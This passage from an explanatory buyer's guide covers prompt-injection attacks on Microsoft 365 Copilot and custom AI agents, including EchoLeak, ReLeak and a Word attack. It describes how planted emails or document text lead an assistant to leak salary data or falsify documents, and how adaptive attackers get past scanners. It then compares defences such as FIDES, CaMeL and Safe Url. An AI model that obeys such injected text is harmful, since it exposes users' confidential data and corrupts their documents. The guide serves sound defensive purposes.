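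Removing a capability would be more thorough. For example, Microsoft could stop Copilot from displaying any image whose address the model had written, though customers would lose some useful images. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) recommends better filtering, isolating what Copilot displays or runs, and keeping trusted and untrusted material apart in the prompt. The last measure is close to Ravia's idea about scope, but it would have to be built into the assistant.

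The Word attack is harder to stop this way because it doesn't need to send data out. It relies on Copilot copying text from a source into a new document, which is what the employee wants it to do. Microsoft could make Word ignore hidden text, but an attacker could put the instructions in visible text deep inside a long appendix. Detection and human checking therefore matter more for attacks that falsify an answer or a document than for attacks that steal data.

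An outside product could also be useful while customers wait for a fix. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took roughly four to seven weeks to fix the code route and 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the others. Customers couldn't close these routes themselves during that time, but a mail filter that caught the emails would have protected them, as would the rule against outside email.

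### Has anyone used these attacks for real?

All five disclosures came from researchers testing Copilot. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. When Cato disclosed ReLeak, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, as both Antipov and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) report. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) says security researchers disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that could let attackers steal data.

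Microsoft's statement carries more weight than Cato's, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search its records for signs of a particular attack, while Cato can see much less. Neither statement rules out an attack that nobody noticed, and EchoLeak was designed so that the employee would see no reference to the malicious email.

Some headlines present security research as real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) goes on to describe a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) calls Varonis's researchers "attackers" in its headline, although its summary credits security researchers with finding the flaw. A buyer who sees such headlines in a sales presentation should check whether there was a victim.

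Chen and colleagues collected injections that real attackers had planted on live websites. Their findings show that attackers are trying prompt injection, but not that anyone has stolen data from Copilot with an email like EchoLeak's.

There is also little evidence that a third-party product has stopped a real injection. Ravia's report includes no case in which Aim's guardrails stopped one at a customer. Check Point used EchoLeak (under the name "EchoLink") to argue that relying on Microsoft's own tools or a mix of separate products leaves gaps, but this sales argument doesn't show that Check Point's scanner would have caught the email. The best evidence that outside scanners can help comes from experiments, such as the *ContextLure* tests of Lakera Guard.

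Researchers have little reason to write about attacks that a scanner stopped, and a customer may not want a vendor to publicise an attempted theft. The shortage of documented cases in which scanners worked is therefore weak evidence that the products fail. A vendor could provide better evidence by publishing an anonymised case that shows what its product flagged and that the assistant would otherwise have followed the injected instructions.

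### What the discoverers sell

Most of the researchers who found these attacks have a commercial interest in the problem. Cato's researchers found both EchoLeak and ReLeak, and the company sells AI security for employees, applications and agents. Varonis and Rubrik sell data security. Måløy published the Word attack on his personal blog.

There is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft confirmed the behaviour Måløy reported and fixed the flaws that Cato and Varonis found. The advice that comes with a disclosure deserves more caution. Aim Labs showed that an email could get past Microsoft's scanner, then recommended its own guardrails without showing that they would block the same email or a version rewritten to evade them.

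## When is a third-party scanner worth buying, and how should it be tested?

A third-party scanner is most useful to a company that runs its own AI assistant, because the company can put the scanner in front of the model and may have no other filter. It is least useful to a company that uses only Microsoft 365 Copilot, because an outside product has no documented way to check the content Copilot retrieves before it reaches the model. Both companies should first limit what the assistant is allowed to do, because these limits can still work after an injection has changed the model's behavior.

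### The case for buying

Many of the injections attackers have planted on real websites are crude, and a scanner can stop a good share of them cheaply. Perplexity's detector cut successful attacks by two-thirds when attackers had only one try. That reduction may be worth paying for, even though a persistent attacker would get past the detector.

A gateway also lets a company write one rule for several assistants, such as a ban on sending payroll data to outside addresses. The rule applies only to traffic that passes through the gateway, so this helps most with assistants whose traffic the company can reroute.

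Logs are useful even when the scanner misses an attack. If salary data leaks, investigators need to know which emails the assistant read and which tools it called. Microsoft logs some of this for Copilot, but an application a company built itself may record none of it unless its developers added logging.

The case for buying a scanner is strongest when an application has no filter. Even then, developers could install a free scanner, and some free ones did well in Liu's tests. A paid product therefore has to detect more, raise fewer false alarms or save enough work to justify its price.

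### The case against

A scanner that overlaps with a built-in filter may catch mostly the same attacks. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding defences can also stop an assistant from working. It tested 66 set-ups with up to four defences at once on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and the table shows three of them.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Attacks tailored to the set-up that succeeded |
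|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The four defences stopped every fixed attack mainly because they stopped nearly everything. In 30 of the 38 failed tasks, the defences conflicted with each other, for example when one reworded text that another needed to check. Fixing these conflicts raised task completion to only 35%. A mail filter in front of Copilot wouldn't interfere with Microsoft's filter so directly, so a Copilot customer mainly risks paying twice for the same protection.

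False alarms from even a single scanner can stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. In the *AutoDojo* tests (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, whichever model the agent used.

An online scanner also gives another company access to confidential mail, which could then leak from that company. Running the scanner on the customer's own servers avoids this but takes more effort.

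False confidence is the hardest drawback of a scanner to measure. A company that trusts its scanner may connect the assistant to more data or drop an approval step, and end up less safe than before. The scanner's blind spots make this worse, because its dashboard shows no attacks both when there were none and when the scanner never received them.

### Limits on what a fooled assistant can do

OpenAI assumes some injections will fool the model and uses source-and-sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security, to limit the damage. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the assistant, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both, so developers look for paths from sources to sinks and block them or add a check.

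In the payroll case, the supplier's email is the source. The tool for sending mail is an obvious sink, but a link or image in the reply is one too. ChatGPT's Safe Url check covers links and images, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A web crawler records addresses that it finds on public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
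2. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another way to do the task, or the user gets a warning and decides.

A web address containing the company's salary figures would not be in the records, so ChatGPT would not load it silently. OpenAI preferred this check to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can forward a request elsewhere, much as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak.

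Safe Url does not check whether a page is truthful or contains an injection. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls Safe Url a significant improvement but says that small leaks are still possible. He also warns that developers who don't know about it may leave it out of new features.

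### Separating instructions from data

FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers, applies limits to all of an agent's tools. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, ordinary software combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who may read every part may read the result:

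{manager, finance director} ∩ {manager, supplier} = {manager}

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might let the agent change a file only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to change it. Another might let the agent send a message only if every recipient already has permission to read its contents. The model cannot override these checks, so persuasive wording in an email cannot change their result.

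When the payroll manager asks for her summary, FIDES stores the forty emails under placeholder names, and the model that plans the work sees only those names. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary. The supplier's instruction could make this model write a false delivery date, but the model can't search for the salary file. If the planning model opens the emails itself, everything it does afterward counts as untrusted. The rule on recipients would then stop it from sending salary data to the supplier, who isn't allowed to read the file.

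CaMeL is a similar but stricter design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model writes its plan as a computer program, and a separate model that can't change the plan handles untrusted data. As a result, CaMeL can't carry out some ordinary requests, such as "do whatever the finance director's email asks".

Both designs make agents less useful. When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. But with those rules on, the agent completed only 59% of harmless office tasks, down from 75%, and 53% of banking tasks, down from 99%. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is supposed to prevent.

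Those figures don't include the time people spend approving an ordinary agent's actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, improved FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the new version completed 59% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50% for the original FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The comparison assumes that people reject every malicious action they are asked to approve, although the researchers acknowledge that frequent requests make people careless.

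### Do limits work better than detection?

Limits stop more attacks in some tests, but detection often leaves the assistant far more useful. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, using 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts a task already in progress. In one, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence citing a false policy to get a refund that is $175 too high. The table gives averages for five models.

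| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed only about one harmless task in eight. The test probably put CaMeL at a disadvantage because many tasks needed amounts or names from retrieved content, and the rules accepted such values only from trusted fields. Progent barely helped because the attacks used tools that the task needed and changed only a value, such as the refund amount.

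Detection had the best balance, but it protected against some attacks better than others. Attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, while those that misstated a fact, such as the authorised refund, succeeded 12.1% of the time. A false statement in a business email looks like ordinary information. A company could catch some of these attacks by having the agent take refund amounts only from its own order records.

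*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. In its small set of new attacks, 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, the detector based on a general-purpose model, but the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. Adaptive attackers have succeeded much more often against PromptArmor, so its advantage could disappear if someone targeted it.

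The designs also depend on how developers set them up. *A2M* (2026) applied FIDES-style rules to an agent with malicious outside tools, and three kinds of attack still succeeded 11% to 23% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear security gain from simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent. *SPIDES* (2026), however, reports that no attacks succeeded against a browser agent whose operator had labelled the parts of each page, and that the agent still completed most of its work.

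Strict limits suit predictable jobs, such as filing invoices under known supplier names. An assistant that has to act on varied outside text needs looser limits, so detection is more useful there. The limits also raise running costs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents that operated a computer used about twice as many tokens with a CaMeL-style design and 30 times as many with a FIDES-style one.

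Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. Developers should therefore check the labels on every tool that brings in outside text.

### Which limits can a gateway enforce from outside?

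A gateway can restrict tool calls that pass through it, but it can't keep untrusted text away from the planning model the way FIDES does, because that separation has to happen inside the agent's software.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a free gateway that comes closer. It adds labels to the results of existing tools and supplies the rules for using them. For each tool, someone has to write a function that works out the labels, and then write or choose a rule. The agent's software must still carry the labels from step to step and check the rules before each call. Microsoft has added experimental support for this to Agent Framework and to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

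An ordinary gateway can enforce simpler limits without the agent's cooperation:

- It can block tools that the agent doesn't need.
- It can allow messages only to approved recipients.
- It can hold destructive actions, such as deleting files, until a person approves them.
- It can refuse to pass recognisable confidential data to tools that reach the open web.

In the payroll case, a gateway could stop the summarising agent from searching for salary files. Like the Copilot Studio hook, it could not keep a false delivery date out of the summary or a link out of the reply.

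### Three buyers

| Buyer | What an outside scanner adds | What to set up first |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only Microsoft 365 Copilot | Checks on mail and files before retrieval, and analysis of logs afterward | Microsoft's own restrictions on what Copilot may use |
| Builds Copilot Studio agents | A check before each tool call | Fewer tools and fixed recipients |
| Runs its own assistant | Checks on retrieved content, tool calls and replies | Limits inside the application |

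**A company that uses only Microsoft 365 Copilot** probably shouldn't buy a gateway just to stop prompt injections. Microsoft's data loss prevention service can already keep outside email and labelled files away from Copilot. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it can also stop Copilot from searching the web, which removes another source of malicious text. The company could limit the rule on outside email to likely targets, such as the payroll manager.

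An outside mail filter had the best chance against EchoLeak and ReLeak. Buying one makes more sense if the company's mail security vendor offers injection scanning at little extra cost.

**A company that builds Copilot Studio agents** can get more from an outside product, because the product can block a tool call before it runs. The company should compare it with Microsoft Defender, which uses the same connection. Microsoft says Defender also detects people probing a public chatbot to find out what tools and data it has, and blocks the resulting tool calls. An outside product is worth adding if it analyses the user's request and earlier tool results as well as the planned call, or if the company already uses it for other assistants.

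The company can also protect itself more cheaply by limiting its agents' tools. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need a tool for sending it. An agent that sends invoices to the finance department could have that address built in, so that an injection couldn't change it.

**A company that runs its own assistant** has the best case for a scanner. Its developers can remove a single suspicious email and still let the model summarise the rest. They can also choose a model that resists injections better and use FIDES for the most dangerous tools. The company could reasonably start with a free scanner and buy a product only if it does better in a trial.

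### Running a trial

A trial should begin by checking what content the product receives. Staff can put a different harmless phrase in an email, a quoted reply, an attachment, a shared document and a web page, ask the assistant to use each item, and look for the phrases in the product's logs. Any phrase that reached the assistant but not the product reveals a source the product doesn't cover. Staff should repeat this on phones and on every kind of computer that employees use.

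The company can then run the product on its own harmless traffic for several weeks, with blocking turned off, and have people review the alarms. The sample should include long threads and mail from the IT, finance and security departments, and it must be large enough to measure a very low false-positive rate. If a scanner raises no false alarms on *n* harmless texts, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts with no false alarms.

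People should run the attack tests and revise their attempts as they go, since scanners that pass static tests often fail against adaptive ones. They can follow the model of AutoDojo, in which an automated attacker is told only whether an injection worked and has six rounds to improve each one. This raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Testers should have at least six rounds, and a company with valuable data should pay for several hundred tries. Testers should use separate accounts with invented data, and the company should check that the assistant's vendor permits the tests.

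The tests should include vague requests as well as precise ones. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, but at most 63.9% when the request was more specific. Testers should also try attacks that falsify amounts and dates, because a scanner that catches commands may miss them.

For every attempt, the testers should record whether the scanner flagged the text, whether the assistant followed it and whether any harm resulted. They should run the same attempts with the product switched off, then let the testers adapt separately to each set-up. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

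| | Product off | Product on |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails flagged | – | 140 of 200 |
| Emails that caused harm | 20 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 95 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

The product detects 70% of attacks sent by email but prevents only 40% of the harm, because most of the attacks it flagged would have failed anyway. It also stops the company from completing seven in every hundred ordinary tasks.

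The company should run these tests on the assistant it plans to use. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that a defence that halved successful attacks on one model might not help another at all. Changing the model is therefore a good reason to repeat the tests.

Finally, staff should test what happens when the security check answers late, goes offline or receives more text than it can handle. If the assistant proceeds in any of these cases, the product fails open, and an attacker may be able to cause the failure with a very long email. This test is especially important for agents built in Copilot Studio because of its one-second limit. Staff should also confirm that someone gets an alert when the check stops working.

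### Questions for the contract

After an acquisition, Forrester recommends pressing the vendor for clear terms on service levels, support and price. A buyer of an injection scanner should also get written answers to more specific questions:

- What text does the vendor store, where, for how long, and who can read it? Can the customer keep only metadata, and does the vendor use the text to train its scanner?
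- Who tested the current version against adaptive attackers, how many tries did they get, and what was the false-positive rate at the same threshold? May the customer run its own tests and share the results?
- How often does the vendor update the scanner, and how quickly does it respond to a new attack? Can the customer test an update before it takes effect, or return to the previous version?
- If the vendor has a new owner, or gets one, how long will it support the product separately? Can the customer leave without a penalty if the owner moves the features into a more expensive package?
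- When the contract ends, can the customer export its logs and rules in a form that other products can read? How soon will the vendor delete the data, including backups, and confirm that it has done so?
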